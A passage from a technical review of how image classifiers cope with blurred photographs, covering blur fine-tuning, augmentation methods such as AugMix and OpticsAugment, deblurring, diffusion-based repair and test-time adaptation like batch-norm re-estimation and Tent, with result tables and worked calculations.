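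Drenkow and Unberath scored the images in ImageNet-C with four quality measures that do not need a sharp original for comparison. For each of three classifiers, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict from the quality score alone whether the classifier labelled an image correctly. They evaluated the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified image receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen misclassified one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the 12 combinations of measure and classifier gave between 0.48 and 0.60.

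Quality scores averaged over whole groups of images correlated slightly better with accuracy. For one classifier, the rank correlation across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity reached 0.43 with one quality measure but was close to zero with another.

They argue on theoretical grounds that a quality score and a classifier's answer are separate calculations on the same image, so the two need not be related unless both depend on the same features. This is correct but doesn't show that the relationship must be weak, because separate calculations can easily agree. The measurements are stronger evidence, but they pool all 15 corruptions, so a measure might still rank degrees of blur correctly and fail only when comparing blur with another corruption, such as fog.

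Drenkow and Unberath propose a new measure guided by the classification task, and report that it correlates more strongly with accuracy. They want such a measure to work without knowledge of the classifier that will receive the images. The changing order of networks in OpticsBench suggests a limit to this, because which of two blurred photographs is harder to classify can depend on the network.

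## Training for blur: exposure, varied augmentation and architecture

The most direct way to make a classifier accurate on blurred images is to train it on blurred images. This is easy, because software can blur photographs that already have labels. It is harder to find out how far the benefit extends to blurs outside the training set, and whether other kinds of training can provide the same benefit without blurred images.

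### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on new images. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 for three passes through the ImageNet training set, blurring each photograph with a kernel from a chosen mixture or leaving it sharp. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent for the original network and for networks fine-tuned on five different mixtures. The numbers in the headings are defocus radii in pixels.

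| Test images | Original | Sharp, 4 | Sharp, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Sharp, 8 | Only 8 | Sharp, camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

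Fine-tuning on sharp images and four defocus radii raises accuracy at radius 8 from 61.0% to 87.0% and lowers accuracy on sharp images by only 0.3 points. Adding only radius 4 to the sharp images improves accuracy on sharp images by half a point. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that moderate blur works as ordinary data augmentation in this case.

Fine-tuning on radius 8 alone gives the best score at radius 8, but it beats the four-radius mixture by only 1.4 points. Accuracy on sharp photographs falls to 16.1%, because they are full of fine detail that the fine-tuning images lacked. This network also does worse than the original on radius 4, camera shake and horizontal motion.

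Even within defocus, training on one blur strength is a poor substitute for training on another. Training on sharp images and images blurred at radius 4 recovers 5.9 points of accuracy at radius 8, compared with 26 for the four-radius mixture. Training on sharp images and images blurred at radius 8 gives accuracy four points below the mixture's at radius 4, although that radius lies between the two strengths used in training.

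The mixture also made the network more confident on blurred images, and the added confidence was justified. At radius 8, the average entropy of its predictions fell from 3.80 to 1.66, equivalent to an even split among about 5 classes instead of 45. The cross-entropy was 1.68, and its gap from the entropy, a rough sign of overconfidence, shrank from 0.06 to 0.03.

Fine-tuning reduces the harm from enlarging blurred pictures but doesn't remove it. At 512 pixels, it raised accuracy at radius 8 from 22.5% to 81.5%, still below the 87.0% at 256 pixels, and lowered accuracy on sharp images by almost 3 points. For the network that labels every pixel, it raised the overlap score at radius 8 from 23.1% to 43.0%, but the fine-tuned network scored 68.2% on sharp images.

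### Which blurs prepare a network for which

Training on either camera shake or defocus improves accuracy on the other, though unequally. Training on camera shake raises accuracy at defocus radius 8 from 61.0% to 82.4%, which is 82% of the gain from training on defocus itself. On camera shake, training on defocus gives about 60% of the gain from training on camera shake itself. The overlap score of Laugros and colleagues, which averages the two directions after adjusting for accuracy on sharp images, is about 0.71.

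The inequality is probably due to the variety of the kernels. Camera-shake training used 10,000 random paths, which weaken fine detail by different amounts in different directions, while defocus training used four disks, which weaken it equally in all directions.

Training on defocus blur, which is the same in every direction, lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur from 83.3% to 80.7%. A defocus disk of radius 4 leaves less than a tenth of the contrast in stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel, whatever their orientation. Horizontal motion over 8 pixels removes vertical stripes of that frequency completely and leaves horizontal ones untouched. Fine-tuning on sharp and defocused images therefore includes images with all their fine detail and images with hardly any, but none that keep it in one direction and lose it in the other. Vasiljevic and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Camera-shake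 training, which includes lopsided kernels, raised accuracy on horizontal motion to 88.5%.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found that networks trained directly on distorted images beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on but generalised very poorly to others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, even though both look like grain to people.

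The two findings are consistent if transfer depends on what information the distortions leave in the image. Defocus and camera shake both remove fine detail but preserve large shapes, so a network that has learned to rely on large shapes can handle either. The two noises disturb fine detail in different ways, and a network can learn to ignore isolated black and white dots without learning to ignore other noise. The drop on horizontal motion is a mild case, within blur, of the failure that Geirhos, Temme and colleagues describe, so "robust to blur" is too broad a description of a network trained on disk-shaped blur.

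### A small share of blurred images is enough

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) measured how many training images need to be blurred. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian blur on 0% to 100% of the training images, repeated each setting ten times, and tested the networks on images that all had the same blur.

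The strongest blur had σ = 2 on images 32 pixels wide, equivalent to σ = 14 on images 224 pixels wide. Networks trained without blur scored about 20% on these images, where guessing would give 10%. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to over 80%, and to about 90% for the two milder blurs. Blurring 5% of the training images, or 2,250, gave most of the improvement, and blurring more than 10% added little. Accuracy on clean images fell as the blurred share grew, especially with the stronger blurs, which is a good reason to keep the share small.

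The experiment used the same kernel in training and testing, so it measures only the effect of exposure to that blur. It doesn't show how the networks would do with a different σ, let alone with motion blur. The results do suggest that networks can learn to handle a kind of blur even when few training pictures have it.

### What changes inside the network

Fine-tuning could work by cancelling the blur in the first few layers, or by making the later layers less dependent on fine detail. To tell these apart, Vasiljevic and colleagues ran a sharp image and its defocused copy through VGG-16. At five depths, they recorded whether each filter responded at each position and counted how often the responses differed between the two images.

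In the original network, blurring the image changed the responses at all five depths. After fine-tuning, it still changed them in the early layers, but much less at the fifth depth and somewhat less at the fourth. Blur-invariant features therefore appeared late in the network. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that early filters may cover too small an area to account for blur, or that invariance is easier to achieve once the features represent objects rather than edges. The comparison used only one image, however.

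In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs blurred with a Gaussian of σ = 1, 2 or 4. They then tested it on 1,000 new blurred photographs, apparently at σ = 4. "Adversarial" in their title refers to common corruptions, not perturbations computed against the classifier.

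| Fine-tuning | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 86.0 |
| σ = 1 | 72.5 | 90.5 |
| σ = 2 | 74.4 | 92.2 |
| σ = 4 | 75.3 | 92.9 |

With 1,000 photographs, each top-1 figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the order of the three fine-tuned versions is less certain than their gain over the original. Fine-tuning on blur hardly changed accuracy on sharp or noisy photographs, and fine-tuning on noise did equally little for accuracy on blurred ones.

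A vision transformer classifies an image using a summary vector that every layer updates. Gao and colleagues applied the model's final classification step to this vector after each layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. After fine-tuning, the correct class emerged in an earlier layer on blurred images, and its probability rose above the original model's in the middle to late layers.

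Gao and colleagues also looked for blur-invariant features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. For each image patch, they compared the features of the sharp and blurred versions at the second-to-last layer. The similarities had almost the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamental changes in the model's representations.

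This seems to contradict the late invariance in VGG-16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoder was used to compare patches, whereas the model's classification is based on the summary vector. Fine-tuning could change how information from the patches is combined in that vector without changing the patches much. Repeating the comparison on the summary vector would test this.

### AugMix, step by step

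Other methods leave blur out and rely on variety in the training images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced one of the best known, AugMix, in 2019. It treats each training photograph x as follows:

1. Make three altered copies, each with a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or shearing the picture or reducing its number of brightness levels.
2. Average the copies with random weights w(1), w(2) and w(3), which add up to one.
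3. Blend this average with the original, using a random m between 0 and 1:

   mixed x = m · x + (1 − m) · Σ w(i) · copy(i).
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed version.

The network then makes predictions p for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the mixed versions, and training minimises

loss = cross-entropy(p, label) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂).

The second term is the consistency loss. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions differ from their average M:

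JS = ⅓ · Σ over the three predictions q of Σ q(c) log(q(c) / M(c)),

where the inner sum runs over the classes c. It is zero when the predictions agree.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "phone" a probability of 0.9 for the original photograph, 0.6 for one mixed version and 0.3 for the other. The average is 0.6 and JS is 0.137. With λ = 12, as Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues used, the consistency loss is 1.64, while the cross-entropy on the original is 0.11. Most of the loss therefore comes from differences between the three predictions, although the network already labels the original correctly.

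AugMix excludes changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness because these might overlap with ImageNet-C, and Müller and colleagues note that it offers no diverse blur kernels. But AugMix can still blur an image, because averaging shifted copies of a picture is a convolution. If it blends a photograph half and half with a copy shifted sideways by 2 pixels, the result is a crude motion blur, equivalent to using a kernel with two entries of one half, 2 pixels apart. Vertical stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel disappear, because the light stripes of one copy fall on the dark stripes of the other, while stripes at 0.05 cycles per pixel keep 95% of their contrast.

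Larger shifts look more like a double exposure, and most chains also apply other operations, so it isn't clear how much of AugMix's benefit comes from this accidental blur. Training a version without shifts, rotations and shears would help to find out. Until then, AugMix is good evidence that a network can improve on blur without an explicit blur operation, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any blur in its training images.

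In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues described earlier, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's error by 11 points on synthetic blur but by only about 4 on real blurry photographs.

Other forms of mixing can do as well as AugMix across corruptions in general. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, trained ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) with various augmentations. AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 72.8, but Mixup, which averages two different photographs and their labels, lowered it to 71.7. They probably used the standard software module for AugMix, which performs the mixing without the consistency loss. This could explain why AugMix did no better.

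### DeepAugment and AutoAugment

DeepAugment passes each training photograph through a second network and disturbs that network as it processes the image. It can set some weights to zero, reverse the signs of others or apply random convolutions, which may introduce blur. The output still shows the object, but with unusual colours, textures and smears. The classifier trains on these pictures with their original labels.

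In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepAugment helped about as much as AugMix on both synthetic and real blur. Combining them helped more than using either alone, so the two methods seem to help in different ways.

A program chose AutoAugment's mixture of operations by trying many combinations and keeping those that gave the best accuracy on clean images. Nobody tuned the mixture for blur, yet Yin and colleagues found that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 88.4%.

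AutoAugment's full list of operations includes a sharpness adjustment, and Yin and colleagues don't mention removing it, so training probably still included some mild blur. That blur is weaker than most of the test blur, so it is unlikely to account for the whole gain of almost 16 points.

The networks that Yin and colleagues trained on every corruption except Gaussian blur scored 94.5% on it. AutoAugment scored 88.4%, achieving 72% of the available gain by that measure. But the 94.5% is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because those networks had trained on similar blurs of matching strength. The AutoAugment network had no information about how strong the blur would be, so its training differed more from the test.

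### Training on lens kernels

OpticsAugment falls between direct exposure and varied augmentation. For each training image, Müller and colleagues choose one of the simulated lens errors from OpticsBench at random, use it to blur the three colour channels separately and, as in AugMix, blend the result with the original in a random proportion. They trained five architectures on 100 ImageNet classes with and without this augmentation, using kernels of severity 3.

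The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 3 for ResNeXt-50, which gained the most overall, and for the much smaller EfficientNet-B0. OpticsAugment included only the first three blurs in training.

| Blur | ResNeXt-50 | With OpticsAugment | EfficientNet-B0 | With OpticsAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astigmatism | 23.0 | 55.9 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| Coma | 26.6 | 55.0 | 30.2 | 45.9 |
| Trefoil | 26.0 | 56.8 | 31.7 | 44.6 |
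| Defocus disk | 25.3 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 39.0 |
| Gaussian | 29.2 | 52.0 | 36.1 | 43.5 |
| Motion | 41.3 | 56.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Zoom | 44.2 | 56.3 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| Glass | 31.1 | 46.3 | 33.3 | 35.3 |

The gains shrink as the test blur becomes less like the training kernels. ResNeXt-50 gains 28 to 33 points on the lens errors it trained on, 23 or 24 on disk and Gaussian blur, and 12 to 15 on motion, zoom and glass blur. EfficientNet-B0 shows the same pattern with smaller gains, down to 2 points on glass blur.

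The disk kernel was not in the training set, but a lens kernel for defocus combined with spherical aberration was, so the disk is new only in a narrow sense. Motion, zoom and glass blur are a stricter test, and ResNeXt-50 does fairly well on them. Training on blur lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points but did not lower EfficientNet-B0's.

OpticsAugment also raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise of severity 3 from 9.1% to 22.4%. In contrast, blur training did not improve the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' vision transformer under noise. OpticsAugment improved ResNet-101, which started at 29.4%, by only 1.6 points. Briefly fine-tuning a model that already handles noise moderately well may leave less room for such side effects than training a fragile network from scratch.

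Müller and colleagues combined OpticsAugment with AugMix. Applying one after the other distorted the images so much that training failed, so they randomised whether each method was applied. For EfficientNet-B0, the combination raised average accuracy on common corruptions by another 3.4 points but slightly lowered it on a set of lens errors with stronger colour fringes. Hardly any of the gain on common corruptions came from blur. Average accuracy on disk, Gaussian, glass, motion and zoom blur at severity 3 rose from 43.0% to 43.7%, while accuracy on speckle noise rose from 30.0% to 43.9%.

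### Steering the early layers

Another approach changes the training objective. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, penalise early layers for responding differently to an image and to its low-frequency version. In each of the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, their method

- applies the layer's filters to the input x,
- removes most of the high frequencies from x with a smooth Gaussian mask on its Fourier transform and applies the same filters to the result x′,
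- adds the mean squared difference between the two outputs to the loss, with a weight of 0.2.

On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% over five blurs but fell from 51.5% to 49.6% over four noises. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 points. Among the blurs, accuracy rose most on glass blur (2.7 points) and least on motion blur (1.1 points). A second method, which pulls the network's representations of same-class images together, raised accuracy on blur by 0.9 points and had a better average over all corruptions.

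Multiplying an image's Fourier transform by a Gaussian mask is the same as applying Gaussian blur, and Ranabhat and colleagues note that the filter blurs the picture. The early layers therefore process blurred images throughout training, but unlike in ordinary exposure, the network never has to classify those images.

A gain of 1.9 points is small for a method with such direct access to blur, and repeated training runs might change it. The penalty's design may partly explain the result. ResNet-18 normally rescales the output of each convolutional layer, so the network can reduce the penalty by weakening its filters, and the rescaling then cancels the effect on later layers. The penalty's location could also be a problem, since the fine-tuned VGG-16 was accurate even though its early layers still responded differently to sharp and blurred images.

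Yang and colleagues also work on the early layers, but for a different reason. They divided the change in each filter's output by the change in the image and found that, in an ordinary ResNet-18, the share of stable outputs falls with depth under all the corruptions they examined. Dodge and Karam had seen the same pattern with one blurred image of a cat. The fine-tuned VGG-16 shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that ordinary training lets small early differences grow and that exposure to blur trains the later layers to suppress them.

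The Suppress and Diversify method adjusts the first-stage filters before the differences can grow. During the first few epochs, it compares the filters' outputs on ordinary images with their outputs on copies with altered contrast and added noise. It records the most stable set of filters, with a bonus for later sets because filters become more informative as training proceeds. It then keeps the more stable half of that set and overwrites the rest with flipped, transposed or reordered copies of that half. In the main experiments, these filters stay fixed while the other layers continue to train. The method adds negligible computing time.

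The selection does not use blur, so the blur results are a fair test of transfer. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet (lower is better) for three networks trained with a modern recipe.

| Blur | MobileNetV2 | Refined | ResNet-50 | Refined | ConvNeXt-base | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 87.4 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 65.1 | 60.1 | 57.4 |
| Glass | 96.9 | 92.7 | 85.9 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
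| Motion | 86.7 | 81.7 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.9 |
| Zoom | 88.5 | 87.1 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 63.3 | 60.6 |

All twelve errors fall. For ResNet-50, the average error drops by about 4 over the four blurs and by 11 over the three noises, so the method helps most with noise, the kind of damage used to select the filters. Accuracy on clean images falls by about 1 point for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-base and rises slightly for MobileNetV2.

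The evidence that the method improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence for why it does. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to alterations that preserve the filters' structure, such as flips. Yet in their tests with ResNet-18, adding random noise to the copied filters worked almost as well, with an average accuracy on ImageNet-C of 35.3%, compared with 35.6% for the structured changes and 32.9% for the ordinary network. Across eight runs with different random seeds, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight beat the ordinary network, but the spread is larger than the differences between most versions of the method.

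### Newer designs and anti-aliased downsampling

In the same table, the average blur error is 17% lower for ConvNeXt-base, a newer and much larger convolutional network, than for ResNet-50 (62.4 against 74.8). ConvNeXt-base also makes 17% fewer errors on clean images (16.0% against 19.3%), so its advantage under blur is about what one would expect from its general accuracy.

Training recipes matter as much as many specialised methods. The older ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested averaged about 80 on the same four blurs. The modern recipe, which trains for 600 epochs instead of 90 and uses several kinds of augmentation, lowered the average to 74.8 before any refinement of the filters.

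One design change addresses fine detail directly. Networks shrink their internal images several times, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. Stripes at 0.45 cycles per pixel then have a frequency of 0.9 cycles per new pixel, which is indistinguishable from 0.1 on the new grid. This effect, called aliasing, turns very fine stripes into broad ones, so later layers receive the same pattern that real stripes at 0.05 cycles per original pixel would have produced.

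A network can come to rely on these false patterns, which blur then removes. A Gaussian with σ = 2 leaves practically nothing of stripes at 0.45 cycles per pixel, so the false broad stripes they produce vanish, while real broad stripes keep 82% of their contrast. The loss of fine detail can therefore erase a coarse signal deep in the network through aliasing, as well as through the non-linear steps described earlier.

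*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) proposed smoothing the network's internal image slightly before shrinking it. A filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ multiplies the amplitude of stripes with a frequency of f cycles per pixel by (1 + cos 2πf)/2. It therefore keeps 97.6% of the amplitude of broad stripes at f = 0.05, but only 2.4% for fine stripes at f = 0.45. Zhang reported that such filters improved both accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and robustness to corruptions.

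Anti-aliasing adds no blurred images to the training set, so any gain it brings on blurred images comes from generalisation, not exposure. The possible gain is limited because the filter removes false coarse patterns, but the network can still depend on real detail that blur removes. At 0.2 cycles per pixel, for example, the filter lets through about 65% of the detail, while a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 leaves only 4%.

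### Larger pretraining

Pretraining on a much larger collection of labelled images also helps modestly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using ten times more labelled images reduced a ResNet-50's error by 6 points on synthetic blur and about 4 on real blur. AugMix, which requires no new photographs, reduced error more on synthetic blur and by about as much on real blur.

Gao and colleagues' vision transformer was pretrained on a collection with about 21,000 classes before it was trained on the usual 1,000. Before any fine-tuning on blur, its top-5 accuracy on blurred images was 86.0%. VGG-16 scored 62.4% under Gaussian blur with the same nominal σ of 4, but the architectures differ and the image sizes may too. The larger collection may well also have contained some blurred photographs. Whatever explains the transformer's higher initial accuracy, fine-tuning on 10,000 blurred photographs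 still added about 10 points to its top-1 accuracy.

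## Deblurring the image or adapting the model at test time

Developers who train a classifier to handle blur have to guess which blurs a camera will produce. They can also wait until the images arrive, then either repair each image before passing it to the unchanged classifier or adjust the classifier itself. Both are forms of test-time adaptation, which means using unlabelled test images to change a model or its input at deployment.

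### Why deblurring is difficult

If the blur kernel is known, software can deblur an image by dividing each spatial frequency by the number that the blur multiplied it by. For the fine stripes in the earlier worked example, blurred with σ = 2, this means multiplying by about 140, which also multiplies any noise or rounding error at that frequency by 140. Where a motion blur has removed a frequency completely, division can't recover it, and the software has to estimate it from assumptions about what photographs usually look like.

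An unknown kernel adds a second problem, which is that the data don't determine a single answer. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. For example, the row of pixels 30, 30, 50, 70, 90, 90 exactly fits both a sharp edge blurred by a three-pixel average and a perfectly focused picture of a soft shadow.

Classification is easier, since a model can often give the right label without distinguishing between the two explanations. This may be why fine-tuning on a mixture of blurs worked almost as well as fine-tuning on the exact test blur.

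### Deblurring with the true kernel

Vasiljevic and colleagues also measured how well deblurring could work at best. They blurred 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a defocus disk of radius 8, deblurred them with a leading method that was given the true kernel, and classified the results with the original VGG-16.

| Network | Test images | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sharp | 90.6 |
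| Original | Blurred | 61.6 |
| Original | Deblurred with the true kernel | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuned on sharp images and four defocus radii | Blurred | 87.2 |
| Fine-tuned on radius 8 only | Blurred | 88.3 |

Deblurring recovered 25 of the 29 points lost to blur, although the classifier had trained only on sharp photographs. Fine-tuning on the mixture did equally well without needing the kernel. The comparison also favoured deblurring because the software-blurred images contained no noise apart from rounding to whole grey levels.

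The deblurring method took about four minutes per image on a GPU of the time. At that speed, one GPU would need about 28 days to deblur the 10,000 test images, whereas the fine-tuned network needs no extra time.

Speed is probably a smaller obstacle now. The 2022 paper *Real-time Blind Deblurring Based on Lightweight Deep-Wiener-Network* aims to deblur images in real time without a known kernel. The accuracy figures from 2016 don't apply to such networks, which may restore images better but also have to estimate the blur. They are also trained on blurred images, so the deblurring network, rather than the classifier, now depends on which blurs were in its training data. If it was trained only on camera shake, that data didn't include blur from a misaligned lens. A fair test would use blurs absent from both networks' training data.

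### Repair with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It can learn to do this from sharp photographs alone, which makes it attractive for repairing unfamiliar damage. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, propose a method called diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which treats each test image x as follows:

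1. Add random noise, so that noisy x = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise. A smaller a means more noise.
2. Remove the noise in steps, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The result should look more like an ordinary ImageNet photograph.
3. At each step, nudge the result so that a coarse copy of it stays close to a coarse copy of x. The method makes these copies by shrinking the picture by a factor D and enlarging it again, and a number w sets the strength of the nudge.
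4. Classify both x and the repaired image, and average the two sets of probabilities.

Across the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, DDA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 18.7% to 29.7% and that of the larger ConvNeXt-B from 45.6% to 49.4%. ConvNeXt-B was less accurate on the repaired images alone (42.8%) than on the unrepaired ones, so its whole gain came from averaging its predictions on the two.

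DDA does much better on noise than on blur. The table shows a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on repaired images alone, for different settings of the third step. Shot noise resembles the grain in photographs taken in dim light.

| Setting | Shot noise | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 19.5 | 13.9 |
| D = 2, w = 6 | 50.4 | 9.5 |
| D = 4, w = 6 (default) | 48.7 | 12.0 |
| D = 8, w = 6 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
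| D = 4, w = 3 | 48.2 | 17.9 |

The nudge accounts for most of the accuracy on noise, but at the default setting it slightly lowers accuracy on glass blur. This is probably because shrinking a noisy picture averages out much of the noise, so its coarse copy is a good guide to the clean image, while the coarse copy of a blurred picture is still blurred. With D = 4, the coarse copy can hold stripes of up to 0.125 cycles per pixel, and a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 has already cut the contrast of the finest of these to 29%. The nudge then keeps them weak. With D = 8, the limit is 0.0625 cycles per pixel, where 73% of the contrast survives, and the nudge doesn't constrain anything finer, so the diffusion model can restore it.

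Glass blur isn't Gaussian, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it predicts the direction of the change in the table. Gao, Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the guidance preserves an image's content but limits repair for some corruptions. With w halved, the ResNet-50 loses only half a point on shot noise and gains almost 6 on glass blur, so the default is a poor choice for someone worried about blur.

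Repairing the image is also slow. DDA took 13.5 seconds per image, and a faster version took 2.4 seconds but lowered the ResNet-50's average accuracy to 27.0%. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites a measurement in which this kind of repair took 810 times as long as ordinary classification.

Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Down the Noise*, combine diffusion-based image repair with updates to the classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, their method beat the best repair-only method by 18% on average, but it beat the best competitor of any kind by only 1.7%. On this benchmark, updating the classifier evidently worked better than repairing the images.

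### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest way to adjust a model changes none of the weights it learned. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the output z of each filter:

normalised z = (z − μ) / σ.

During training, μ and σ are the filter's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. At deployment, the network normally uses fixed values estimated from the training set. (A learned scale and shift then follow, which matter for the next method.)

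Blur makes the fixed normalisation values wrong. Suppose the output of an edge-detecting filter has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 on sharp photographs, but a standard deviation of only 2 on blurred ones. Dividing by 10 then gives a standard deviation of 0.2, although later layers were trained on outputs with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by 2 instead restores the expected range. This lets later layers respond to the edges that remain, but it cannot restore those that the blur erased.

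A few test images give only a rough estimate of the new statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the training values (subscript s, for source) with values from n test images (subscript t):

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ,

σ² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ².

N acts as a count of imaginary training images. For the edge filter, σₛ² is 100 and σₜ² is 4. With N = 16 and 8 test images, the mixed variance is 68, so the correction is slight. With 64 test images, it falls to 23.2, much closer to the true value for blurred images.

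The table gives mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C (lower is better) for ResNet-50 networks with three kinds of training.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 test images | Thousands of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adaptation helps even networks that were already robust, so it provides a benefit that varied augmentation doesn't. For the standard network, 16 to 32 images gave nearly the full benefit, and mixing the statistics of a single image with the training statistics lowered the error to 71.4. With standard or AugMix training, the error fell on every corruption, including all four blurs. The same kind of adjustment produced the large gain under Gaussian blur that Mummadi and colleagues found, as described earlier.

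Schneider and colleagues also found that a network's error correlates with the distance between the training and test statistics. A line fitted to this relationship on ImageNet-C's spare Gaussian blur could predict accuracy on other blurs without labels. Predictions made this way, from one spare corruption in each category, were off by 5 to 15 points on average.

### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and train the network during deployment. After normalisation, each filter's output passes through a learned scale γ and shift β. Tent adjusts these numbers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and leaves the rest fixed. For each batch of test images, it

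- replaces the training statistics μ and σ with those of the batch,
- makes the predictions,
- computes their average entropy, which is high when the network is unsure,
- changes every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, ready for the next batch.

The method needs no labels because entropy depends only on the predictions. On ImageNet-C, it lowered a ResNet-50's average error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating statistics alone.

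Lower entropy does not reliably mean higher accuracy. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues show that confident predictions are more often correct, but across the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C (a version with 100 classes), the change in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in loss. Tent also makes a network more confident whether or not its predictions are right. A system that asks the user for another photograph when confidence is low could therefore sometimes fail to ask when it should.

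### How much adaptation helps with blur

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared three methods on CIFAR-10-C. The third, EATA, is a version of Tent that learns only from selected images. Each method started afresh for each combination of corruption and severity, and received images in batches of 200. The table gives the average gain in accuracy in percentage points.

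| Corruptions | Re-estimated statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Digital | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics provides over 90% of Tent's gain on blur. Gains are generally largest when the corruption is most severe. Across all corruptions, Tent added 4 points at severity 1 and 25 at severity 5.

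Each method lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, including defocus at severity 1. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate there, so adaptation had little to correct. Replacing statistics from the whole training set with those of 200 images may also introduce small errors.

EATA's results stay within 0.1 points of those from the re-estimated statistics on average, which suggests that its extra learning did almost nothing. The settings may explain this. EATA skips an image if the model's prediction for it is too similar to the average of earlier predictions, and Guha Majumdar and Saha set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. With ten classes and an even average, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, so EATA would skip practically every image after the first batch. With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be 0.03, below the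 limit. The result is therefore weak evidence against EATA in general.

### Is this out-of-distribution generalisation?

These methods reach low error on blur absent from training by using images from the shifted distribution. When Schneider and colleagues adapt a network to thousands of pictures with the same blur, the network has had some exposure to that blur before it makes its final predictions. Low error after such adaptation is a weaker goal than low error on unseen changes, which requires a network to classify accurately from the first blurred picture it receives. These methods are better described as domain adaptation, the older name for adjusting a model to a new distribution with examples from it.

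The weaker goal is still useful. A slide scanner that is slightly out of focus blurs every image in much the same way, and a hospital can easily collect a few dozen unlabelled slides. A phone app that receives one photograph from each user doesn't have a set of similarly blurred images to adapt to. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting ImageNet-C results separately for no adaptation, adaptation to 8 images and adaptation to the full set, which would distinguish the two goals.

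DDA and deblurring come closer to the stricter goal because they can work on a single image with fixed models. DDA uses a diffusion model trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy on glass blur was low. Deblurring did far better on defocus blur, but it used the true blur kernel.

### When adaptation fails

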